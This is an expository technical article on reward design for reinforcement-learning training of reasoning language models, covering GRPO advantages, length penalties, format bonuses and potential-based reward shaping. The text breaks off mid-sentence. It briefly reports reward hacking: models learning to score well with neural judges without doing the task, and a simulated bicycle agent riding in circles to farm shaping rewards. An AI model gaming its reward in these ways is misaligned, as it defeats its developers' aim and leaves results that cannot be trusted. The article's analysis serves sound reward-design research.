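# Length penalties and format rewards in the training of reasoning models: how they change the objective

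## How reasoning models are trained with rewards

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate work, sometimes tens of thousands of words, before it gives an answer. Developers produce much of this behaviour with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a scoring rule gives each attempt a numerical score called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. In mathematics and programming, the reward is usually based on whether the final answer is correct, and developers often add other terms to it. A *format reward* raises the reward when the output has a required structure, regardless of its content, and a *length penalty* lowers the reward as the response gets longer.

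The optimiser then tries to maximise the total reward. The model with the highest total may not be the one that gets the most answers right. The difference between the two depends on the size and shape of the added terms, and on seemingly minor arithmetic in the training algorithm.

### Text generation as a decision process

Language models read and write tokens, chunks of text about the size of a short word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampler draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text.

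Reinforcement learning has a standard description for step-by-step processes of this sort, the Markov decision process, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, fit text generation into it as follows. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far. An action is the choice of the next token. The move from one state to the next involves no chance, since the new state is just the old one with the chosen token on the end. The episode stops when the model produces a special stop token or uses up its token budget. The *policy* is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each next token. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ with tokens $y_0, y_1, \dots$, the policy $\pi$ gives the whole response the probability

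$$\pi(y \mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$.

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set the reward to zero at every token except the last, where the complete response $y$ to prompt $x$ receives its score $R(x,y)$. The goal of training is to find a policy that maximizes the expected value of $R(x,y)$ over prompts and the policy's own responses. A policy that reaches the maximum is an *optimal policy*, and there may be many.

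Many reinforcement learning problems also use a discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks a reward for every step it takes to reach it. Work on language models mostly leaves this out. For example, *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on estimating how well a half-finished response will score, sets the factor to 1. A correct answer after 15,000 tokens then earns the same reward as a correct answer after 300, so a policy that is always correct is optimal whether its responses are long or short.

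The one exception is the length cap, a maximum number of tokens that developers set to make sure generation ends. A response that reaches the cap is cut off, usually before it gives a final answer, which is called *truncation*. Caps have grown a lot. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a cap of 1,024 tokens. A year later, the same company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with a cap of 32,768 tokens and raised it to 65,536 after 8,200 training steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that accuracy and response length both jumped at that step, so even a limit set for practical reasons can affect what a model learns.

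### The task reward

The *task reward* is the reward for doing what the model is being trained to do. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a program determines this reward using fixed rules. On a mathematics problem, the model must put its final answer in a specified place, such as a box, and the program compares it with the known answer. On a competition programming problem, the program checks the model's code with a compiler and a set of test cases. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network to judge these problems because it had seen models in large training runs learn to get high scores from such judges without doing the task well, which is called reward hacking.

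*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses a simple task reward of +1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the reference answer and −1 otherwise. Answers to competition problems include fractions, roots and formulas, which can be written in many equivalent ways, and a program that has to recognise them all will make mistakes. The DAPO team therefore had a language model rewrite questions so that the answer became an integer. If the original answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the new question asked for $a+b+c$.

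The checker reads the final answer. The reasoning that the model writes before it is called the *chain of thought*. Developers commonly ask the model to put this reasoning between *think tags*, a pair of markers that separate it from the answer shown to the user. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's prompt specified think tags around the reasoning and another pair of tags around the answer, and its training included a format reward for using the think tags.

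A task reward of this kind puts no direct constraint on the chain of thought. A response with muddled reasoning gets +1 if its final integer is right, and a sound one gets −1 if it reaches the length cap before giving its answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, still rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, with one attempt per problem. Its responses also grew steadily longer, although the reward had no term for length.

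### The group-relative advantage

The optimiser needs to compare each reward with what the model usually gets on that problem. A correct answer should produce a large update if the model nearly always fails the problem, and very little if it nearly always succeeds. Proximal policy optimisation, the older standard method, gets this comparison point from a second model that estimates how well each partial response will turn out, but training that model takes a lot of compute. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs less compute. The policy answers the same question several times, and GRPO compares each response's reward with the rewards of the others. *DeepSeekMath* reports 64 responses per question, while DeepSeek-R1 and DAPO used 16.

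For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the *group-relative advantage* of response $i$ is

$$\mathrm{adv}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. Every token in the response gets this same number. If it is positive, the update makes the response more likely; if it is negative, less likely. This is a blunt instrument: a correct response with three pointless detours in it has its detours reinforced along with everything else.

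Suppose a model generates four responses to one problem, with a cap of 20,480 tokens as in DAPO. Responses A and B are correct, but B uses more than four times as many tokens as A. Response C is short and wrong. Response D reaches the cap without giving an answer, so the checker marks it wrong.

| Response | Final answer | Length in tokens | Task reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 4,000 | +1 | +1 |
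| B | correct | 18,432 | +1 | +1 |
| C | wrong | 1,000 | −1 | −1 |
| D | wrong (truncated) | 20,480 | −1 | −1 |

The four rewards have a mean of 0 and each differs from it by 1, so the standard deviation is 1 and the advantages equal the rewards. This calculation divides the sum of squares by $G$. Some implementations divide by $G-1$, which would give advantages of about ±0.87 here, with the same signs and ordering. The calculation doesn't use the lengths.

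The advantages here are +1 and −1 because half the responses are correct. If only A were correct, the mean would be −0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87, so A would get an advantage of about +1.73 and the three wrong responses would get about −0.58 each. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the general formula, in which a correct response gets $\sqrt{(1-\hat p)/\hat p}$ and a wrong one gets $-\sqrt{\hat p/(1-\hat p)}$, where $\hat p$ is the fraction of the group that is correct. A response's advantage is therefore larger in magnitude when its outcome is rarer in the group.

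### Why only differences within a group matter

Adding 5 to all four rewards in the table also raises the mean by 5, so the advantages do not change. Multiplying all four by 10 also multiplies the standard deviation by 10, so the advantages again stay the same. Rewards of 1 and 0 would therefore give the same advantages as +1 and −1. A bonus that every response in the group earns likewise has no effect on that update, however large the bonus is.

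Subtracting the mean from the reward discards little that the optimiser needs, and Han and Hu give a short proof. Policy-gradient methods, the family that GRPO belongs to, estimate the direction of improvement by averaging $R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over sampled responses, where $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ is the change in the model's parameters that makes response $y$ more likely. Because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1, the average of $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own responses is exactly zero. Subtracting any number that does not depend on the response therefore changes the noise in the estimate but not its average direction.

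The group mean does depend slightly on the response, because it includes the response's own reward. The effect is to multiply the gap between the response's reward and the average of the others by a constant, $(G-1)/G$. In the example, the other three responses average −1/3, so A's reward is 4/3 above their average, and GRPO's numerator is $3/4 \times 4/3 = 1$.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective, because the standard deviation varies from question to question. Davis and Recht (2025) derive the effect for rewards that take only two values in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a given question correctly. If the mean is subtracted but there is no division, training maximises the average of $p$ over questions. With the division, and in the idealised case of very large groups, it maximises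 the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. This function increases with $p$, so a policy that is always right is still optimal, provided the model is flexible enough to reach it. The function's slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which equals 2 at $p=0.5$ and about 10 at $p=0.01$ or $p=0.99$, so a small gain in $p$ counts for more on very hard or very easy questions. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer this weighting to the equal weighting used without division. Their argument also relies on rewards having two values, whereas a reward that combines correctness with length can take many.

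A group in which all the rewards are equal contributes nothing because every numerator is zero. For a question with success probability $p$ and right-or-wrong rewards, the chance that a group contains at least one success and one failure is $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$ (*Prompts Live on an Arc*, 2026). With 16 responses and $p=0.95$, this chance is about 56%, so nearly half of the groups for such a question contribute nothing. DAPO discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. If a developer instead keeps the all-correct groups and adds a length penalty, the penalty is the only source of reward differences within them, so it provides their entire training signal.

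GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* defined it, also makes the update depend on response length. It averages over the tokens within each response, so each token's share of the update is the advantage divided by the response's length. In the example, every token of C gets −1/1,000 and every token of D gets −1/20,480, which is about twenty times weaker. Liu and colleagues argue that this favours short responses among the correct ones and long responses among the wrong ones, and that it may explain part of the growth in response length during training. They propose removing the divisions by length and by standard deviation. DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so a token in a long response weighs as much as a token in a short one. These choices leave the reward function unchanged but alter how strongly the same rewards act on responses of different lengths.

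### Why developers add further rewards

A and B have the same advantage in the table although B costs 4.6 times as many tokens. Whoever runs the model pays for those tokens in computing time, and the user waits for them. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, describe the problem as overthinking, long chains of thought on questions that do not need them, and add that the extra text can also lead a model away from an answer it would otherwise have got right. The usual remedy, which they set out before criticising it, is a total reward of the form

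$$r_i=r_i^{\text{acc}}+\lambda\, r_i^{\text{len}},$$

with $r_i^{\text{acc}}$ for correctness, $r_i^{\text{len}}$ a term that never rises as the response gets longer, and $\lambda$ a weight that the developer picks. Any term that joins the task reward in this way is an *auxiliary reward*.

Developers also add reward terms that have little to do with cost. Some reward a fixed format, so that a checking program can find the answer and compare it. Others are meant to make the chain of thought easier to read. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single response. For the successor model, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, and kept it although its own tests showed a slight loss of performance. Other terms are meant to keep training stable. DAPO found that a flat penalty for truncated responses made the reward noisy,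 because good reasoning could be penalized for its length alone, and replaced it with a penalty that grows gradually near the length cap.

Most developers add all the reward terms together and compute the advantage from the sum. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines this practice using groups of two responses and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one response earns neither reward and the other earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the other earns both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO assigns the same pair of advantages in both cases, about −0.71 and +0.71 (with the $G-1$ convention), because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. The weight on an auxiliary reward is therefore a poor guide to how strongly that reward will influence training in any particular group.

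## Policy invariance, and why a length or format reward lacks it

Reinforcement learning researchers were adding extra rewards long before language models, mostly to speed up learning. They call this reward shaping. An agent that gets a reward only at the goal may wander for a very long time before first reaching it, so the designer adds small rewards for signs of progress. The agent may instead learn to collect these small rewards without reaching the goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

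In Klassen's example, each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives +100. The designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction, so a step forward now gives +2 and a step back still gives −1. Going forward and back therefore gains 1 per round trip, and an agent that does this forever collects more reward than one that reaches the goal. Subtracting 3 for each step back fixes this, because a round trip then totals −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

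### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this repair. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the *potential*, to every state $s$. When action $a$ takes the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent receives its usual reward plus

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The theorem is that every policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. This guarantee is *policy invariance*, and it holds for any choice of $\Phi$. A badly chosen potential can slow learning down, but it can't change which policies are best. When $\gamma=1$, the theorem also assumes that every policy eventually reaches an end state where no more rewards are available.

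The proof comes down to a sum in which almost everything cancels. For an episode that visits states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, the added rewards come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last cancels, because it is added when the agent arrives at a state and subtracted when it leaves. The term $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on where the agent starts, so no action can affect it. If the last potential is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the expected total of every policy shifts by the same amount.

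Klassen points out that the identity holds for all policies, not only the optimal ones, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. This is useful for language models because training generally stops at an improved policy that still gets many problems wrong.

### What the converse does and doesn't establish

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward does not have the potential-based form, then there are some transition probabilities and some task reward for which it makes the agent's best policy suboptimal for the original task. The converse does not imply that this happens in every decision process.

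The stronger reading has a simple counterexample. Suppose a prompt has exactly one correct response, worth +1, and every other response is worth −1. Add a random bonus between 0 and 0.5 to each response. These bonuses aren't potential-based when the potential at the end must be zero, yet the correct response still has the highest total. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

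A reward without the guarantee can also be very helpful, but a developer has to test it to find out whether it is. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write shaping rewards for agents in small grid-world puzzles, and they state that these rewards carry no invariance guarantee. In one puzzle, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. It succeeded 2.3% of the time without shaping and 97.6% of the time after the language model had revised its reward in response to diagnostics from short training runs. In another puzzle, where the agent has to avoid lava, it succeeded 38.2% of the time with rewards that the language model wrote in a single attempt and 64.4% of the time without shaping, although results varied a lot between the ten training runs.

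### The potential at the end of an episode

The sum above leaves one term, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, the discounted potential of the state in which the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that this term can change which policy is optimal. In its example, an agent in a state with potential 0 can move to end state $g_1$, which has reward 0 and potential 1,000, or to end state $g_2$, which has reward 100 and potential 10. Under the original reward, $g_2$ is the better choice. With the shaping reward added, $g_1$ is worth $1000\gamma$ and $g_2$ is worth $100+10\gamma$, so the agent prefers $g_1$ whenever $\gamma$ is greater than $10/99$, or about 0.10.

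Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final move. That doesn't solve the problem, because the same uneven potentials could occur one step earlier. His solution is to set the potential of the end state to zero and still give the difference in potential as the reward for the final move. This offsets whatever reward was added by rising potentials or subtracted by falling ones along the way.

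The 1999 theorem needed this repair in 2017 because its original setting, with $\gamma<1$, lets the process run forever, while training code stops the episode at an end state. In the original setting, an agent that reaches an end state stays there and collects $\gamma\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_N)$ at every later step. After discounting, these rewards add up to exactly $-\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, which cancels the problematic term. Stopping the episode removes these rewards, so the term remains. With $\gamma=1$ and a single end state, the term is harmless because every episode receives the same amount. Text generation usually has $\gamma=1$ but a separate end state for every response, so the term can differ between responses.

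For example, suppose a response has three tokens, the last of which is the stop token. Let $\gamma=1$, and let the potential after $t$ tokens be $\Phi=-c\cdot t$ for some small positive $c$.

| Token | Potential before | Potential after | Reward if the end keeps its potential | Reward if the end has potential 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −c | −c | −c |
| 2 | −c | −2c | −c | −c |
| 3 (stop) | −2c | −3c, or 0 | −c | +2c |
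| Total | | | −3c | 0 |

If the final state keeps its potential, the result is an ordinary length penalty of $c$ per token, and a five-token response loses $5c$. If the final state has potential zero, the five-token response loses $c$ on each of its first four tokens and gets $4c$ back at the stop token. Its total is 0, the same as for a three-token response, so maximising the total does not favour the shorter one.

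### Any reward on a finished response can pass for a difference of potentials

In a grid world, many routes lead to the same square, but in text generation the state is the prompt plus every token so far, so two different responses never end in the same state. This creates a slight problem for the formula $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$.

Any score $g(x,y)$ for a finished response $y$ to prompt $x$ can be written as a difference of potentials. Let the potential be $g(x,y)$ at the end of each response and 0 everywhere before that. With $\gamma=1$, the difference is then 0 at every token except the last, where it equals $g(x,y)$. Length penalties and format bonuses therefore both fit the formula, and only the terminal condition rules them out. Showing that a length term fits the formula doesn't establish invariance without also checking the potential at the end of the response.

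Under the terminal condition, a potential-based reward adds the same total, $-\Phi(s_0)$, to every response to a given prompt, so it cannot favour one finished response over another.

Some other terms also keep the ranking of all policies, but not many. With $\gamma=1$, the new total must have the form

$$a\,R(x,y)+b(x),\qquad a>0,$$

where $R(x,y)$ is the task reward and $a$ is the same for every prompt. In other words, the developer may add a constant that depends on the prompt, and may multiply the task reward by a positive number. Ng and colleagues list this kind of rescaling alongside potential-based rewards as a change that preserves optimal policies.

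Suppose the task reward takes only two values, one for correct responses and one for wrong ones. If one policy always writes a particular correct response and another always writes a different correct response, they earn the same task reward. An added term that differs between the two responses breaks this tie and so changes the ranking of the policies. To preserve the ranking, the added term must therefore be the same for all correct responses to a prompt and, by the same reasoning, the same for all wrong ones. Such a term can only widen or narrow the gap in reward between correct and wrong responses, or reverse it if the developer has made a serious mistake.

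Preserving only the set of *optimal* policies is a weaker requirement. If every prompt has at least one correct response, the added term must still be the same for all correct responses to a prompt, but it can vary among wrong ones as long as the correct ones still have the highest total reward. A penalty that applies only to wrong responses meets this requirement. It still affects which wrong answers the model gives, which could matter a lot for a model that can't solve every problem.

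### Per-token costs, format bonuses and overlong penalties

The four responses from the earlier example can serve as a test. A is correct at 4,000 tokens, B is correct at 18,432, C is wrong at 1,000, and D was cut off at 20,480. Suppose also that B and C put their reasoning between think tags, A did not, and D was still reasoning when it was cut off, so it never closed its tags.

The table shows the total reward under three common additions: a penalty of 0.00005 per token, a bonus of 0.5 for complete think tags, and an *overlong penalty*, which applies only near or beyond a maximum length. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes the standard overlong penalty, which grows linearly inside a buffer just before that maximum and is combined with the task reward using a weight. The example uses a buffer of 4,096 tokens, across which the penalty grows from 0 to 1.

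| Response | Task reward alone | With per-token cost | With format bonus | With overlong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | +1 | 0.08 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| C | −1 | −1.05 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| D | −1 | −2.02 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The task reward ties A with B and C with D. Each of the three additions breaks both ties, so none of them preserves the ranking of policies. None preserves the set of optimal policies either, because each gives the two correct responses, A and B, different rewards. A policy that always writes A and one that always writes B are both optimal under the task reward, but adding the format bonus makes the first suboptimal, and adding either length term makes the second suboptimal.

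A per-token penalty is like the three-token example without the final reward that cancels the earlier penalties. It applies to every response and grows with length until the cap, so no positive $c$ makes it policy-invariant. A smaller $c$ weakens the preference for short answers relative to correctness but does not remove it.

A format bonus that the model can earn only once gives it no incentive to ride in circles, but can still change which course of action it prefers. Wang and colleagues make both points about one-time bonuses in their grid worlds, where a typical example is +0.2 for picking up a key. To make the format bonus policy-invariant, the developer would have to add 0.5 when the model closes its tags and subtract 0.5 at the stop token. Under GRPO this would have no effect, because the two amounts cancel in the response's total reward.

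Only part of the overlong penalty breaks policy invariance. An extra penalty on D alone would leave the set of optimal policies unchanged, since D is wrong anyway. The buffer breaks invariance because B gave a correct answer inside it and lost half a point. On a prompt where the model never writes more than a few thousand tokens, the penalty is zero for every response the model produces and will have no effect on training. It still isn't policy-invariant, because the theorem covers all possible responses.

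Some length penalties also depend on the other responses in the group. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tests a rule that scales the penalty by the mean and spread of the correct responses' lengths. The theorem does not directly cover a reward like this, which changes as the policy changes.

For most of these terms, the lack of invariance is deliberate. A developer who adds a length penalty wants the model to stop treating A and B as equally good. But under the theorem, the developer has no assurance that the change ends there. An added term can simply favor one correct answer over another, or it can change the objective so much that a wrong answer earns the highest reward.

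### Predicted length as an objective and as a potential

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, set out both options side by side. They trained a model that predicts, at each token, how much of the response is still to come. Their training target charges $1-\gamma$ for every token before the stop token and discounts later charges, which for $n$ remaining tokens adds up to

$$-(1-\gamma^{\,n}).$$

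The value is always between −1 and 0 and approaches 0 as the response nears its end. With $\gamma=0.997$, which was used for one family of models, the value is about −0.26 with 100 tokens remaining and −0.95 with 1,000.

In reinforcement learning, this quantity can be used as an objective. The developer adds the length return to the task reward with a weight $s$, which favours short responses if it is positive and long ones if it is negative. Zhang and colleagues state that this changes what the policy is trained to maximise, and they recommend it when the developer wants to trade quality against cost.

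Zhang and colleagues also propose using the prediction as a potential, with the potential at the stop token set to zero. A token that brings the predicted end closer then earns a higher reward than one that moves it further away. Over the whole response, the rewards sum to a constant that depends on the prompt, so the objective stays the same. They suggest that the token-by-token signal could still help the optimiser assign credit to the tokens that mattered. There is no evidence yet on whether it helps, because all their experiments used the length model during text generation and none used the signal in reinforcement learning.

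The proposal may not help much. According to Klassen's slides, an ideal potential is the optimal value function, which is the best expected reward from each state onwards. In a grid world where each step gives a reward of −1, the distance to the goal gives a good approximation of this value. But when a language model earns +1 for a correct answer of any length, the number of tokens left doesn't estimate its chance of being right. A model 50 tokens away from a wrong answer would still have a high potential. Invariance prevents this from changing the best policy, but it doesn't make the signal informative. The proposal would again do nothing under GRPO, so it needs an algorithm that assigns credit to individual tokens.

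The discount factor needs care as well. Zhang and colleagues state that the shaping reward and the task return must use the same one. Suppose a developer leaves the task reward undiscounted, as is usual for language models, and computes the shaping reward with $\gamma=0.997$. The cancellation is then incomplete and leaves

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{N-1}|\Phi(s_t)|,$$

which is a bonus that grows with every token. A thousand tokens at a potential of around −0.9 would earn about 2.7, more than the gap of 2 between a right and a wrong answer. The mistake turns a signal meant to point towards the end of the response into a reward for rambling. Discounting the task reward at 0.997 too would restore the cancellation, but a correct answer after 1,000 tokens would then be worth only 5% of its face value, which is itself a strong preference for brevity. The simplest way out is to keep 0.997 inside the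 length prediction and use $\gamma=1$ for the difference of potentials. The theorem allows this because it accepts any $\Phi$.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the shaping version has advantages over a penalty on total length, partly because it preserves the original optimum. For a developer who wants shorter responses, preserving that optimum is a reason not to use the shaping version.

### Potentials that change during training

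Zhang and colleagues write that the most stable choice is to train the length model first and then freeze it. A developer might want to keep updating the length model, since its predictions are for a particular policy and training changes the policy. They advise against this because the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, had examined this assumption much earlier. They observed that existing proofs required the potential of a state to stay the same, and they extended the guarantee to potentials that change. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, give the form that the reward has to take:

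$$F_{t+1}(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s')-\Phi_t(s),$$

where $t$ is the time at which the agent arrives in $s$ and $t+1$ the time at which it arrives in $s'$. The sum still cancels, because the amount subtracted on leaving a state is the amount added on entering it, even if the potential has changed in between.

When the model leaves a state, the code must subtract the same potential it added when the model entered. Suppose that potential was −0.5, and an update raises it to −0.3 before the model leaves. If the code subtracts the new value, the two terms sum to $-0.5+0.3=-0.2$ instead of zero, and only responses that pass through that state lose 0.2 of reward.

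Behboudian and colleagues found a related error in a published method that learned its potential during training and assigned it to pairs of states and actions. They showed in theory and in experiments that the method could change the optimal policy, although its inventors had claimed that it was policy-invariant if the potential started at zero everywhere. The term left after the cancellation is the *current* potential of the first state and action, not the initial one, and it varies with the action.

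Müller and Kudenko rely on the dynamic result in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026). They train agents on simulated robot tasks while continuing to update a potential learned from a vision-language model's judgements of images. After each update, they recompute the shaping rewards of all stored experience with the new potential. They keep the potential of end states at zero.

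The same approach would work for text. A developer could score each batch of finished responses with one version of the length model, keep the potential at the stop token at zero, and update the length model only between batches. Within a batch, every response to a given prompt would then receive the same added total. The cancellation still holds, although Zhang and colleagues are right that the 1999 theorem doesn't cover this case. The remaining argument for freezing the length model is practical. In an algorithm with a second network that estimates future rewards, each update to the potential makes those estimates out of date, and the network has to relearn them.

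## Three ways an added reward can change the outcome

The theorem seems to imply that length and format rewards shift the optimum, because they are not potential-based. Developers add these rewards to shift it, so they would seem to get the result they asked for.

The first step of the argument is sound, but the claim that the penalty shifts the optimum is true only in a weak sense. A penalty that scores two correct responses differently changes the set of optimal policies, but it may only remove some of them. The policies that remain were already optimal, so no accuracy is lost. The theorem doesn't distinguish this harmless case from one where the new best policy gets more answers wrong.

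Designers intend only some of the effects that rewards have on length and behavior. Someone who adds a length penalty wants shorter answers but probably doesn't want the model to give up on hard problems, which the same penalty can cause. Some length incentives also come from a discount factor or a line of code that averages over tokens, which nobody chose for its effect on length.

The argument also assumes that training finds the optimum, and it often stops well short of it. An added reward can therefore have three different effects:

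- It can choose among policies that were already optimal, for example by favouring the shortest of many correct answers.
- It can trade accuracy for something else, such as fewer tokens.
- It can change what training reaches, although the best policy is the same.

### When a length penalty only breaks ties

A length penalty merely breaks ties if every correct answer outscores every wrong one and the model can reliably produce a short correct answer.

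Every correct answer outscores every wrong one only if the added reward is small enough relative to the gap between their task rewards. Suppose the task reward is +1 or −1, the length penalty is $c$ per token, and the cap is $M$ tokens. The longest correct answer scores $1-cM$ and the shortest wrong one scores just under −1, so $c$ has to stay below about $2/M$. With a cap of 20,480 tokens, the limit is about 0.000098, and the penalty of 0.00005 in the earlier example is below it. If the task reward is 1 or 0, the limit halves to about 0.000049, and the same penalty is slightly too large. The same reasoning applies to a format bonus. With a gap of 2 between right and wrong, a bonus of 0.5 is safe, but a bonus above 2 would rank a wrong answer with tags above a right answer without them.

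This condition is enough if the comparison covers every conceivable policy. Each question has a shortest correct response, often little more than the answer in a box. A policy that always writes that response is never wrong, and no correct response is shorter. But it would have to give the answer to every competition problem without working it out. A real model can't do that, which is why the condition about reliability is needed.

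In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) multiply the reward for a correct answer by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every reasoning token. They prove that in a finite set of policies, if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, the best policy under this reward has the highest accuracy in the set and, among the policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful responses on average.

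The paper's motivating example has three policies. Two always succeed, and the third is quicker but sometimes fails. Suppose the reliable policies take 3.2 and 3.6 steps on average, and the quick one takes 2 steps and succeeds 90% of the time. At $\gamma=0.99$ their values are about 0.978, 0.974 and 0.891, so the shorter of the two reliable policies is best. At $\gamma=0.8$ the values are 0.61, 0.56 and 0.72, so the unreliable policy is best. The change occurs at $\gamma$ of about 0.92.

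How close $\gamma$ must be to 1 depends on the problem and the set of policies. Ayoub and colleagues suggest lowering $\gamma$ until training accuracy starts to fall. For each model and dataset, they selected the setting that gave the shortest responses while matching the training accuracy of the undiscounted run. This cut the average response length of one 7-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths problems by 22% with no change in accuracy. Because they selected settings this way, the result is good evidence that some settings shorten responses without lowering accuracy, but it doesn't show that discounting does so in general.

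They conclude that length and accuracy don't conflict until responses fall below some threshold, and they extend this to small per-token penalties. The extension requires different response lengths to give equal or nearly equal accuracy, so that the penalty can favor the shorter one. This requirement isn't met if every extra stretch of reasoning makes the model slightly more accurate.

### A worked model of the trade between accuracy and length

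The following model is an illustration and is not fitted to data. Suppose that a response of $L$ tokens is correct with probability

$$p(L)=1-e^{-L/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ measures how hard the problem is. After $\tau$ tokens the model is right 63% of the time, and after $2\tau$ tokens 86%. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and each token costs $\lambda$. The policy picks the length that maximises $p(L)-\lambda L$.

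It should keep writing as long as the next token adds more to the chance of being right than it costs. The next token adds $e^{-L/\tau}/\tau$, and setting this equal to $\lambda$ gives

$$L^*=\tau\ln\frac{1}{\lambda\tau}$$

if $\lambda\tau<1$. Otherwise even the first token costs more than it adds, and $L^*=0$. Accuracy at the best length is $1-\lambda\tau$.

| Problem | Cost per token | Best length in tokens | Accuracy |
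|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (τ = 2,000) | 0.0001 | about 3,200 | 80% |
| Hard (τ = 8,000) | 0.0001 | about 1,800 | 20% |
| Easy (τ = 2,000) | 0.00001 | about 7,800 | 98% |
| Hard (τ = 8,000) | 0.00001 | about 20,200 | 92% |

At the higher penalty, the hard problem gets fewer tokens than the easy one. The first token on the hard problem adds 0.000125 to the chance of success, only slightly more than the penalty of 0.0001 per token, while the first token on the easy problem adds 0.0005. As problems get harder, the best length rises until $\tau$ is about 3,700 and then falls, and from $\tau=10{,}000$ onwards the best response is empty. The developer sets one penalty for every problem, but it lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points on the easy problem and by 80 on the hard one.

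The model assumes that the policy can tell how hard a problem is. A policy that couldn't, and that wrote the same number of tokens for both problems, would earn the most reward under the higher length penalty by writing about 3,000 tokens for each. It would solve the easy problem 77% of the time and the hard one 31% of the time. So under this reward, learning to recognise hard problems makes the policy worse at solving them.

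In this model, a length penalty low enough to do no damage also saves no tokens. With a cap of 20,480 tokens, any penalty below about 0.0000097 leaves the response to the hard problem at the cap.

Real models may do better than this if long reasoning sometimes leads them to wrong answers, because shortening it would then not reduce accuracy. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small reasoning model's correct responses to 500 maths problems averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519. This gap doesn't show that cutting the long responses short would have made them right, because hard problems produce both long responses and wrong answers.

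Su and Cardie (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Right*, trained a model with a reward of exactly this form, 1 for a correct answer minus a fixed penalty per token. For about 100 training steps, responses got shorter and accuracy stayed close to where it began. Then both length and accuracy fell sharply. Su and Cardie call this collapse and attribute it to an excessive penalty. They also tested an adaptive version, which began with a penalty of 0.001 per token. In the worked model, a fixed penalty of that size makes an empty response the best one for any problem with $\tau$ above 1,000, and their model was averaging about 5,000 tokens on its training problems. On that reading, the collapse happened because training was approaching the optimum of the penalised reward, and the good checkpoints were intermediate points on the way to it.

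The adaptive version raises the length penalty when training accuracy is above a reference of 0.62 and lowers it when accuracy is below. The penalty reached zero by about step 100, and responses levelled off at 1,500 to 2,000 tokens. From then on, the model trained almost entirely on the task reward.

### Charging only correct answers for their length

*Correctness gating* gives a reward for brevity only to responses whose answer is correct. In the worked model, a wrong answer then earns 0 whatever its length, and the policy maximises

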